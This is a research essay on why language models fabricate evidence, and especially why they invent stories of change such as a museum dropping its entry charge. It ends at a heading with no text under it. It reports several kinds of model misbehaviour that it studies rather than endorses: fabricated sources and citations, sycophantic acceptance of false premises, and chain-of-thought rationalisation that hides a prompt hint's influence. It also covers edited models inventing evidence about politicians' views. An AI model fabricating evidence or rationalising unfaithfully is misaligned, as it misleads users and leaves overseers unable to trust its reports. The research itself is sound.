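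*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts (2026)* similarly distinguishes rules, which carry over to new cases, from isolated facts, which a model can only memorise. The way museums word announcements follows rules, but whether a particular museum made an announcement is an isolated fact. A model can therefore reproduce the wording without having memorised the fact.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico (2026)* describes single neurons in Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models, that each respond to one person or place. Suppressing such a neuron made the model much worse at retrieving facts about that entity, but it still completed the prompt fluently and did about as well as before on other entities. The experiment doesn't show whether the model replaced the missing fact with the most typical answer or just a plausible one.

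Some of the questions in a model's fine-tuning examples are about things it never learned in pre-training. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate (2024)* reports that as test questions became less familiar, models' answers drifted towards the typical answer given to those questions in fine-tuning. Models that differed only in how the researchers had labelled the unfamiliar examples fell back on different answers.

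This is probably the best available evidence that a model that lacks a fact falls back on a familiar pattern, and it also shows that the pattern doesn't have to come from the news. A model fine-tuned to answer hard requests for evidence with dated announcements would default to announcements, while one fine-tuned to answer "I can find no evidence of that" would default to that honest answer. Outsiders rarely know what examples a commercial chatbot was fine-tuned on.

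### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Developers train chatbots to decline some questions, so when a chatbot fabricates an answer, it does so despite that training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of part of the network from 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

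Michael Batkin is not a known sportsman. When the researchers asked which sport he plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in any chat, was behind this reply. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and topics suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the same familiarity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

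The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. His name activated some of the familiarity features, although Haiku evidently could not recall any of his papers. It declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, it also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

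If the model handles museums as it handles people, it should fabricate evidence most often for museums that are famous enough for it to recognise but whose entry terms it never learned. It should decline to answer more often when the museum is obscure. The Batkin case also shows how much a question's wording determines the answer. Once the model no longer refused, it still named a sport because the question was about a sport, and only the choice of sport looked random.

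Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They often had to push features well beyond their ordinary activity to get an effect. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied that problem using similar features that other researchers had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Turning the "unknown entity" feature far up raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. They also compared questions that used something's full, common name, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, with questions that used a rarer name, such as "BFP4F".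 Accuracy was about 11 points higher with the common name. Copying only the "known entity" feature into the question with the rare name recovered none of that gain, but copying the model's whole internal state at that point recovered nearly all of it.

Familiarity clearly affects whether a model answers. In matched questions, Gemma declined 28 points more often for unknown entities than for known ones, and the larger Llama 3.1 8B declined 45 points more often. Che and Li cast doubt on the idea that one feature works as the switch. They tested different models than Lindsey and colleagues did, so the account of Haiku may still be right, but the strong interventions needed in Haiku are a reason for caution.

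Another follow-up, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, the study compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of a refusal. On average, the answer token scored higher for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst. This comparison predicted whether the model went on to answer or decline in almost 98 per cent of cases.

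The researchers traced the outcome to a small part of each network, typically about 5 per cent of its components. The components that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Even after the researchers amplified the components that favour declining a thousandfold, some models still favoured answering unanswerable questions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control (2026)* reports a consistent finding. The model it examines reliably separates invented names from real ones internally, and even obscure names from common ones, but the internal direction that detects unfamiliarity differs from the one that controls the response.

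A model therefore seems to answer rather than decline, even when it contains signs that it lacks the fact. The models here are small, and the leading chatbots of late 2026 may decline more reliably.

### When a frequent pattern displaces a rarer fact

A model can also get facts wrong that were in its training text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

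To study this in a controlled setting, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences, all of them true by construction. The sentences came in pairs that shared most of their words but differed in one detail, which determined the ending. One version appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then gave the model the rarer detail and measured how often it produced the more common ending, relative to how often it did so when that ending was correct.

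This error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 added as much error as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It also rose with the size of the model and with the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing detail. The lines fitted to artificial data predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8 per cent.

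The length of a prompt can change a chatbot's answer. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box is both alive and dead until someone looks. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version with a dead cat. When the question was short, the model put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0 per cent. When they included the word "dead" in a longer description of the box, it answered 50 per cent, which is the answer to the usual puzzle.

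A request about free museum entry has the same structure. Most of its words also occur in reports about other museums, and only a short name identifies this one. If the typical text about museums and free entry reports the end of a charge, the model may repeat that story and overlook the name, which is the one detail that makes it false. But overshadowing favours whatever is frequent, so where price lists and visitor pages outnumber the news, it should push the model towards stating a charge. The experiments support the mechanism, but none of them compares claims that something changed with claims that it stayed the same. Which of the two overshadowing favours here therefore depends on the make-up of the training text.

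The effect of size may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models were better at the typical colours of objects, although the two seem to conflict. A typical colour is a generalisation, and larger models generalise better. A museum that kept its charge while others dropped theirs is an exception, which a strong tendency to generalise can override. A larger model could therefore estimate more accurately how few museums drop their charges and still be more likely to get this one wrong. However, the controlled experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's training text, so the cat example remains anecdotal.

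### The museum sentence, word by word

Suppose a model has begun to answer but has no facts about the museum. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that it gives each of three possible next words after each of four openings. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | "announced" | "dropped" | "charges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The museum | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
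| In March the museum | 15 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Free entry for all: in March the museum | 15 | 10 | 0.1 |

The word "museum" already makes "announced" more likely, because institutions, unlike buildings, make announcements. The date has a stronger effect. "In March" needs to be followed by something that happened in March, so "charges", which describes a standing practice, hardly fits. The mention of free entry then makes "dropped" more likely, because dropping a charge is one of the few things a museum can do in a single month that results in free entry.

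A date makes an event likely to follow, but the event may not be a change. After "In March the museum announced that it was", likely next words include "opening", "closing", "extending" and "dropping". If the topic is free entry, "dropping its charge" fits best. But a model could also write "In March the museum announced that entry would remain free", which reports no change.

Kalai and colleagues stress that their bounds apply however a model produces its text, so word-by-word generation is not itself the cause of the falsehood. A model that generates text this way can still plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often has candidate rhymes active before it begins the second line. It might likewise have "free entry" active in advance and write towards it.

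### Form should follow genre

If a date and an institution's name bring out the verbs of news, other openings should bring out other patterns. A user could ask for support for the same false claim in different kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Likely invention | Change story? |
|---|---|---|
| News item | The museum announced in March that it was dropping its charge. | Yes |
| Legal brief | A non-existent case in which a court held that the museum may not charge | Only if the court reversed an earlier rule |
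| Manual for staff | Admit all visitors at the north door without a ticket. | No |
| Encyclopedia entry | Entry has been free since 2001. | Usually, because "since" implies an earlier charge |

This mechanism therefore predicts news of change only where the prompt resembles news or another genre that dates its facts. The effect could be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of a model's fabrications that open with a date report a change, against 5 per cent of the rest. If 40 per cent of its fabricated news items open with a date, 23 per cent of all those news items will report a change (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05). If only 2 per cent of its fabricated manual entries open with a date, about 6 per cent of all those entries will report a change.

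Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, plausible for a computer science thesis, and a wrong year. When they asked an open model for his birthday as a day and month, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In each case the question fixed the type of answer, and the model gave something that fit. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* adds a small experiment on form alone. In two small Gemma models, the researchers copied internal activity from a run that produced clean JSON, a data format, into a run that would have wrapped the JSON in extra markup. The markup disappeared in all ten trials, and the content stayed the same. This shows that a model can hold the form of an answer separately from its content, though a genre is much more than a file format.

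No study appears to have asked models to support the same false claim in several genres and counted the change stories in each. Such a study would also need to include a plain request, such as "Show me that entry is free", because people talk to chatbots that way and the request doesn't look much like the start of a news item. If change stories were common in the replies to that request too, they might come from fine-tuning examples or from web pages that the chatbot found in a search. If models wrote about dropped entry charges as often in staff manuals as in news items, genre could not be the main cause. The cause would then have to be something that all these requests share, such as the conflict between the claim and the information the model already has about the museum.

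## The view that a story of change makes a false claim fit the record

In any genre, a request to support a false claim conflicts with what the model has learned. If guidebooks, ticket sites and the museum's own pages all list a £12 charge, a model that writes "entry is free" must either contradict them or explain the difference. The announcement in March that the museum has dropped the charge explains it, because every one of those pages could have been correct when someone wrote it.

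On this view, models fabricate news of change because it is an easy way to make a false claim consistent with what they learned in training. Unlike the over-reporting of change, this would directly explain why stories of change might be more common among fabrications (*f*) than among true answers (*t*). A true claim usually agrees with what people have written, so the evidence for it doesn't need to reconcile it with the record. The exception is a claim that became true only recently, for which the right evidence is a genuine report of change.

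### Revising a belief or updating it

The theory of belief change, a branch of logic, distinguishes two ways of coming to accept that entry is free. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Katsuno and Mendelzon use "revision" for adding new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for recording a change in the world. One of their examples of an update is entering a 5 per cent pay rise for Joe in a salary database, where the old figure was correct until the rise. They argue that the standard rules for rational revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, need drastic changes before they can describe updates.

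Someone who finds nobody selling tickets at the museum could revise ("I was wrong, it doesn't charge") or update ("They must have dropped the charge"). *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes revision as deciding which beliefs to discard, and update as deciding which changes in the world led to the new observation. It adds that revision can work even in a changing world, as long as the truth of the statements involved doesn't change. For example, "The museum charged in November 2025" stays true if the museum later drops the charge, while "The museum charges" becomes false.

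If *C*(*t*) means "the museum charges at time *t*", then ten sources with dates from *t*₁ to *t*₁₀ support *C*(*t*₁) through *C*(*t*₁₀). The user wants support for not-*C*(now), which none of the ten contradicts. The conflict comes from an assumption, which people rarely write down, that the charge has lasted from *t*₁₀ until now. A story of change therefore requires dropping only that assumption, whereas "The museum has never charged" requires rejecting all ten sources.

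The size of this advantage depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each source has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and that 2 per cent of museums drop their charge in a given year. If the latest source is three months old, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that the museum has dropped its charge since. If the sources err independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Even with only two independent sources, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 per cent, which is still lower than the chance of a change. But if all ten copied the same price list, the chance that they are all wrong is 5 per cent, ten times the chance that the museum has since dropped its charge.

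Denial isn't the only alternative:

| Way round the record | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The museum has never charged for entry. | Every source that lists a charge |
| Exception | Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month. | No source, but it supports a weaker claim |
| Misattribution | The £12 in the guidebooks is for the special exhibition. | The plain meaning of every source |
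| Change | The museum announced in March that it was dropping its charge. | The assumption that the charge has lasted |

An exception, such as a free day, is the strongest alternative to a story of change. It contradicts nothing, many museums do have free days, and a hurried reader may not notice that it falls short of "entry is free". Misattribution works only if the reader believes in a widespread mistake, but a single confusion can account for all the sources. Unlike a story of change, misattribution also works for facts that can't change.

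*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that models do anything like this. It argues that language models may never learn how to revise beliefs. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and human feedback uses a fixed set of labels, so neither requires a model to take in new information about the world over time.

However, a model could write a reconciling story without changing its beliefs. People who make surprising claims often explain why they differ from what readers have heard, and "this changed recently" is a common explanation. A model could learn that pattern from its training text as it learns any other. In that case, the need to fit the record would be less a separate cause than a particular learned habit.

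### Where change stories should appear

If this view is right, models should fabricate stories of change for facts that can change but not for fixed ones. If the museum opened in 1851, no announcement could change the opening year to 1871. A model asked to support the later date would have to write that the sources are wrong or that people have misread them. It could still invent news, such as a historian's discovery, but the discovery would change only what people know about the museum.

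Models seem to have the information they would need to treat mutable and immutable facts differently. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six large language models and consistently found differences between the two kinds of fact in the models' confidence, their internal representations and how they responded to updates.

The invented change should also be dated near or after the knowledge cutoff. It has to come after the latest source that contradicts the claim, and for a well-documented fact, that source will date from shortly before the cutoff. If the model wrote that the museum dropped its charge in 2016, years of later price lists would contradict it.

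In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly models hold false facts added through training, and sorted those facts by how much the models' earlier training contradicted them. They note that for events after the training cutoff, there is "No contradicting training data". One example is the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025. They then trained 20 false facts into one small model and looked for a signal inside the network that distinguished them from true ones. The signal they found identified most of the false facts, but none of those about events after the cutoff.

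A model therefore offers little resistance to an invented event after its cutoff. But Slocum and colleagues found that ignorance alone does not make a model expect change. Even before any training, their model tended to favour the false versions of events after its cutoff. They explain that the true events were surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and that in the false versions these events had not happened. When it had no claim to support, the model leaned towards things staying as they were. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about this period.

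Stories of change should also become more common when the user states the contrary record, as in "Every guidebook lists a £12 charge. Show me that entry is free." The prompt then contains the conflict, so the model doesn't have to recall the record. This prediction is hard to test because wording that states the record can easily suggest a change as well.

Comparing museums with well-known and little-known prices would help to separate this view from the idea that models fall back on the patterns of news when they lack a fact. If that idea is right, change stories should be most common for museums whose price the model never learned. If the stories instead serve to make a false claim fit the record, they should be most common where the model has learned the price well, because otherwise there is no learned price to reconcile with the claim.

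### Whether models adjust facts to suit an answer

The view assumes that a model can reach a conclusion first and then fit the supporting facts to it. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation and mostly study it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an answer into the prompt ("the answer is C") and asked the model to justify its answer. Models usually gave that answer and a justification for it, though they would often have given a different answer without the hint. The hint's influence almost never appeared in their explanations. A user who asks for evidence of free entry gives the model a conclusion in much the same way.

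Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation in models that were given no hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one book is longer than another and the same question with the books swapped. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them. They put each question to each model ten times, and flagged a pair if the model gave mostly the same answer to both versions and that answer matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short budget for extended reasoning to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

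In many of the flagged pairs, the model changed a fact between the two versions of the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently put the novel *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages. It gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of its ten answers to one version and about 600 in all ten answers to the other, and each figure supported a yes to the version in which it appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning correctly dated the Hindi film *Taal* to 1999 in both versions of another question, but it placed a lesser-known Tamil film, *Puratchikkaaran*, before or after 1999 depending on which would support a yes. When the researchers asked only for that film's release date, with extended reasoning switched off, the model replied that it had no specific information.

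The Claude example is close to what the view requires. The model kept the date it had learned and varied the one it hadn't, much as a story of change keeps the known charge and adds invented events from after the latest source. But page counts and release dates are fixed facts, and the models gave different values for them. Neither model invented an event to explain the difference, such as a later edition that cut 200 pages.

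Arcuschin and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation, that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the answer may then follow from those facts. They doubt that this explains everything, because in about 18 per cent of the flagged pairs (the median across eight models) the model switched arguments without changing its facts. In about 52 per cent, only the facts changed. They suspect rationalisation there too, since the model had the right value for one version of the question, but differences in recall are harder to rule out in those pairs.

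Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested cause and effect more directly. In five small models, they could usually predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the models towards wrong answers. Sometimes a model invented a false premise that supported the wrong answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. Other times it listed true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

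Their printed example of an invented premise is "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", which a model wrote to defend an implausible sentence about sport. A person's sport can change, so the model could have written "Messi left football for basketball last year", which would have been consistent with all its information about his career. Instead, it wrote a plainly false statement. The worked examples in the prompt may be partly responsible, since they gave the model a short pattern of reasoning to follow and left little room for a story of change.

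### Invented changes around fixed facts

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat a false statement in the prompt as their own knowledge. They report that a model trained this way may invent authorities to support the false statement and dismiss the true account as outdated. Calling the true account outdated is close to telling a story of change, because information about the world usually goes out of date when something changes.

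They also print complete responses, drawn at random from those in which a model acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt. In four of them, the false fact meets something that conflicts with it:

| False fact | Conflicting information | The model's way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. | Apple's own history page gives Cupertino, 1976. | In 2006 Apple rebranded its Cupertino offices as its "global headquarters", which misled people. |
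| The *Titanic* sank near Hawaii in 1925. | The ship sailed the Atlantic. | A Pacific route opened in 1923. |
| Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. | Business registries list an office in Albuquerque in 1975. | Albuquerque was an early place of work, not the founding site. |
| Netflix began in Los Gatos in 1998. | The user has checked reference works that state the opposite. | There is no contradiction. |

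Facts about foundings and shipwrecks don't change, so on a simple reading of the prediction none of these responses should include a change story, but two do. In one, the rebranding doesn't make the false founding date true, but it explains how people came to believe the real one, so the response is a misattribution that includes a change story. In the other, the Pacific route makes a sinking near Hawaii possible without denying the ship's Atlantic service.

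Fixed facts evidently have mutable facts around them, such as where a company has its headquarters or which route a ship sails, so the prediction has to be narrower. A recent change can't make a false claim about a fixed fact true, but an older change can help to explain away the evidence against it. The older change needn't be dated near the cutoff, and neither the headquarters change nor the route change is.

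The other two responses use rival strategies, reinterpretation and denial. The question about Microsoft mentioned a later move to Seattle, but the model reinterpreted the Albuquerque address when it could have used the move in a story of change. Four responses are too few to estimate how common each strategy is. The models' training may also have encouraged news of change, because it used invented documents, including news articles, and many of the invented facts were events after the cutoff.

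### Politicians with the opposite opinions

The closest study to a direct test concerns political opinions, which a politician can change at any time. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) took 2,178 opinions of 261 American public figures from OnTheIssues, a website that records politicians' positions. Each opinion is for or against something, and together they cover 19 categories of issue. Cao and colleagues kept only the opinions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could already reproduce. They then altered the models, one opinion at a time, to give the opposite of the recorded position. They wanted to show how someone could misuse such alterations to change a public figure's image.

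GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 2, under instructions to ignore whether any of the evidence was true. An answer got 0 if it did not clearly state the opposite opinion. It got 1 if it stated that opinion with no evidence, or with evidence that was contradictory or unsourced, and 2 if it offered consistent evidence with sources. The researchers also scored samples themselves and agreed with GPT-4.1 in more than 95 per cent of cases.

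With one editing method, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.99 on plain questions about a person's opinion, and Mistral averaged 1.30. When the prompt also asked for evidence, the averages rose to 1.91 and 1.90. The maximum score is 2, so an average of 1.91 means that at least 91 per cent of answers got full marks. Asking for evidence was therefore enough to make the edited models produce consistent support for a false claim almost every time.

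The weaker answers show that a conflict with the record doesn't by itself lead a model to write a story that resolves it. When asked a plain question about Kamala Harris's position on an absolute right to own guns, the altered Llama model replied only that she supports it. The altered Mistral model gave the same false opinion, then added that this was "a bit misleading" because she advocates gun control, and cited a bill to ban assault weapons. It didn't connect the false claim to the true record, although a sentence such as "She changed her position in 2022" would have removed the contradiction.

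The one printed answer to a demand for evidence also contains no change story. It supports the false claim that Donald Trump favours an unrestricted right to abortion by citing a 2019 *Guardian* article in which he supposedly called abortion a matter of personal freedom. The answer doesn't mention him ever holding a different view.

Cao and colleagues print several longer exchanges from a different variant of the alteration, after which the models gave evidence without being specifically asked for it. These exchanges therefore do not illustrate the score of 1.91. In one set, the altered Llama model's output says that Trump supports expanding Obamacare, the health insurance law he has long opposed. When the user asks how Trump feels about the idea, the model fabricates a newspaper interview and some tweets, and describes his position as having "been consistent throughout his presidential campaign".

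Another plain question on the same subject does produce a change story, but not one about Trump's opinion. The model writes that in January 2017 he signed an order repealing a ban on federal funding for the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. This meets the rule for a change story, but it doesn't reconcile Trump's supposed support with his known opposition, which the answer never mentions. It would add to a count of change stories without supporting the view that models write them to make false claims fit the record.

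The models' responses to a challenge are the most useful for that question, because the user then states the contrary record. Three such exchanges are in print:

| False opinion | How the user challenges it | The altered model's response | Change story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. | She has been a strong proponent of them, so why suggest that she "actually opposes" them? | She has not been a strong proponent. | No |
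| Trump supports legally requiring employers to hire women and minorities. | He has historically opposed this, so why say that he "now supports" it? | He announced support for an equal pay law in 2016 and "now supports" it. | Doubtful |
| Trump supports expanding Obamacare. | He has consistently opposed it, so "How did this shift come about?" | He called the law a disaster in 2012 but backed expansion in 2016, "a shift from his previous position". | Yes |

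The Obamacare response fits the view because it keeps the record of Trump's opposition but moves it into the past and invents a turning point. The same altered model had described his position as consistent, so changing the question was enough to replace a stable opinion with a reversal.

But all three users state the contrary record, and the responses vary with what else the users wrote. The user who asks about Harris doesn't suggest that she has changed her mind, and the model denies the record outright. The user who asks about hiring includes the word "now", which the model repeats. The user who asks about Obamacare assumes a shift and asks how it happened. If a conflict with the record were enough to produce a story of change, the model should have told one about Harris too.

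The dates don't fit the prediction either. The model puts Trump's change of mind in 2016, years before the end of its training text, which must include much about his later attempts to repeal the law. A politician's statements from a famous election may be easier to imitate than something he might have said after the cutoff.

These are selected examples from two small models, and Cao and colleagues did not code whether any answers described a change. Their full results suggest that models often give up the false claim when challenged instead of defending it. In one test, the altered Llama model averaged 1.71 on the opening question, 0.65 after one challenge and 0.0 after a second, which means it had abandoned the false opinion in practically every conversation. The altered Mistral model fell from 1.84 to 0.57. An altered model also differs from an ordinary chatbot asked to support a false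 claim, because the alteration changes the opinion it attributes to the person even when nobody has suggested that opinion.

Someone could apply the rule for change stories to answers about all 2,178 opinions, but would first have to sort the challenges by their wording. Cao and colleagues had another model write the challenges, and the sample they gave it to imitate is a question about why the chatbot is saying that Trump "now supports" something, so many of the others may contain the same hint of a change.

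## The view that the question supplies the change

The user who asked how Trump's shift on Obamacare came about had already supplied the reversal, so the altered model only had to fill in the details. People often ask about changes in ordinary questions too, such as when a rule changed, why someone resigned or what replaced a law, and sometimes the change never happened.

"When did the museum drop its charge?" presupposes that the museum once charged and no longer does. Only the date is missing, so a model that accepts the premise can complete the story of change by answering "In March". Similarly, "Why did the director resign?" leaves out the cause, and "What replaced the old pricing rule?" leaves out the successor.

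On this view, models are ready to fabricate because they tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and the question determines the form of the fabrication. This could produce change stories even if neither the training text nor the record of past prices favoured change. The share of change stories among fabrications (*f*) would depend mainly on what people ask. If most users asked who designed the museum's non-existent east wing, for example, models would mostly invent architects.

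### Overrulings that never happened

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this. They put more than 800,000 queries about American federal court cases to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of the queries asked for ordinary facts, such as who wrote an opinion, but two kinds had a false premise.

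One asked in what year a Supreme Court case had been overruled, meaning that a later decision had ended its force as a precedent. No later decision had overruled any of the cases in question. The other asked about a judge's dissenting opinion in a case where that judge had not dissented. The cases and judges were all real. Dahl and colleagues counted any answer that went along with the premise as a hallucination, and any failure to provide the requested information as acceptable. They used 1,000 cases for each row of this table, which gives the share of hallucinations in per cent:

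| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later decision overruled this Supreme Court case | 53 | 82 | 100 | 3 |
| This judge dissented (Supreme Court) | 69 | 34 | 99 | 0 |
| This judge dissented (appeals courts) | 84 | 41 | 98 | 2 |

Every hallucination in the top row is a change story, because it reports that a precedent no longer binds other courts. The hallucinations in the other two rows describe opinions that nobody wrote, and they report no change in the law. So the same models produced change stories or other fabrications depending on what the question presupposed. This fits the view, but the set-up hardly allowed any other result, since a question about the year of an overruling can only lead to a change story or no answer.

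The choice of questions can distort a count of change stories. If we pool the Supreme Court answers, change stories make up 43 per cent of GPT-4's hallucinations, 71 per cent of GPT-3.5's and half of PaLM 2's. These figures are high because half of the questions presupposed an overruling. A count based on real conversations would have the same problem unless someone recorded what the users asked.

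Dahl and colleagues' results give no sign that models generally accept false premises about change more easily than other false premises, though they can't rule this out. GPT-3.5 accepted the false overruling far more often than the false dissent, but GPT-4 did the reverse, and PaLM 2 accepted nearly everything. Dahl and colleagues write that the overruling question produced the most hallucinations, possibly because it is more complex. That is true of the Supreme Court average across the four models (59 per cent against 50), but only because of GPT-3.5. The two questions also differ in more than whether they presuppose a change. The overruling question can be answered with a single number, while the dissent question requires something about a named judge's reasoning.

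All four models are now several generations old, and these rates should not be read as estimates for current chatbots.

### Why Llama 2's low rates are misleading

Llama 2 seems to have done best by a wide margin. In many of the false-dissent examples, however, it rejected the premise by wrongly stating that the case or the judge did not exist. Dahl and colleagues still counted these answers as successful rejections because they tested for that error separately.

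In that test, Llama 2 wrongly denied that 30 per cent of real Supreme Court cases existed. When the prompt included three worked examples, it denied that any of the cases existed. It also nearly always gave a wrong year for cases that the Court had overruled. Its low rates therefore come largely from its tendency to deny that cases exist. A program that replied "no such case" to every question would have scored zero, the best possible result.

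Newer methods for catching false premises have a similar fault, in that they often fail to accept true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave models individual presuppositions and asked whether each was true. On presuppositions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 per cent of the false ones but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. It did better on simple facts from a database, rejecting 94 per cent of the false presuppositions and accepting 76 per cent of the true ones. Among the methods they compared, the ones that were best at rejecting false presuppositions tended to be worst at accepting true ones.

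Wang and colleagues also read 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found a false presupposition in about 13. They then scored each method on a realistic mixture:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on true premises).

On this measure, the best method was to ask the model the question without mentioning false premises, even though a model asked this way rarely rejects one. This may help explain why chatbots still accept premises they could have checked. If most questions have true premises, a developer who wants the best average performance has a reason to let the model accept premises without checking them.

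### False premises in newer models

More recent models accept false premises less often, but the tests are too different to show by how much. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three freely available models in July 2026 on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart, the PDPL. Some questions paired a real article with another article's subject, such as "Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification to the supervisory authority?" The models accepted the wrong article number in ten of 52 responses (19.2 per cent) and rejected it in 63.5 per cent.

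A premise is easier to reject when the question is yes-or-no than when it asks for a year, and Alrajeh's instructions also let the models say that they were unsure or that no such article existed. The false premise was a wrong number and involved no change, so the result is evidence about agreement with users but only indirect evidence about change stories.

Alrajeh also set trap questions, which asked for articles that don't exist. The models correctly declined to name an article in 89 per cent of responses about the GDPR, but in only 50 per cent of those about the PDPL. Asking in Arabic or in English made little difference. The models had evidently learned the GDPR much better, and knowing the real text seems to have helped them reject a false premise. If so, a question about when a museum dropped its charge should mislead a model more often when the museum is obscure, which is the opposite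 of what we would expect if the need to fit the record explained the fabrications.

One of the traps reverses the usual situation, because the change was real and the question presupposed that nothing had changed. Saudi Arabia repealed Article 32 of its law, so the right response to a question about what the article covers is that it no longer exists. In two of four responses, the models instead described the article as if it were still in force. Those answers shared the question's presupposition, as we'd expect if models take the form of their answers from the question. But four responses are very few, and Alrajeh's scoring doesn't distinguish responses that invented a subject for the article from those that gave its old one, which would be stale rather than fabricated.

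*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study, with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts in which one act repeals, corrects, completes or extends the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent when given both documents. The researchers then altered the documents to mislead the model, for example by changing the date an act took effect or which act took precedence. Accuracy fell to 14.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options, even though the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading text.

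With altered documents, Gemini's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 7.1 per cent on questions about repeals, and from 100 to 7.0 per cent on questions about acts that extend another act's validity. It was about as easy to mislead about laws that end as about laws that continue, which again suggests that it is not especially easy to mislead about change. However, an altered document about a repeal could have made the old law seem to be still in force.

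These errors were about supplied documents, and none came from a user's mistaken belief. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to sources differs from agreeing with users, so a model that accepts an altered statute may still contradict a user who gets the law wrong. Multiple-choice questions also don't require a model to write its own evidence.

Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, responded honestly to 80 per cent of a deliberately difficult set of questions with false premises. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 76 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for 57 per cent. These figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises part of the system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. The summary doesn't separate premises about change from other premises, and newer models may do better.

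### Facts that change and questions about change

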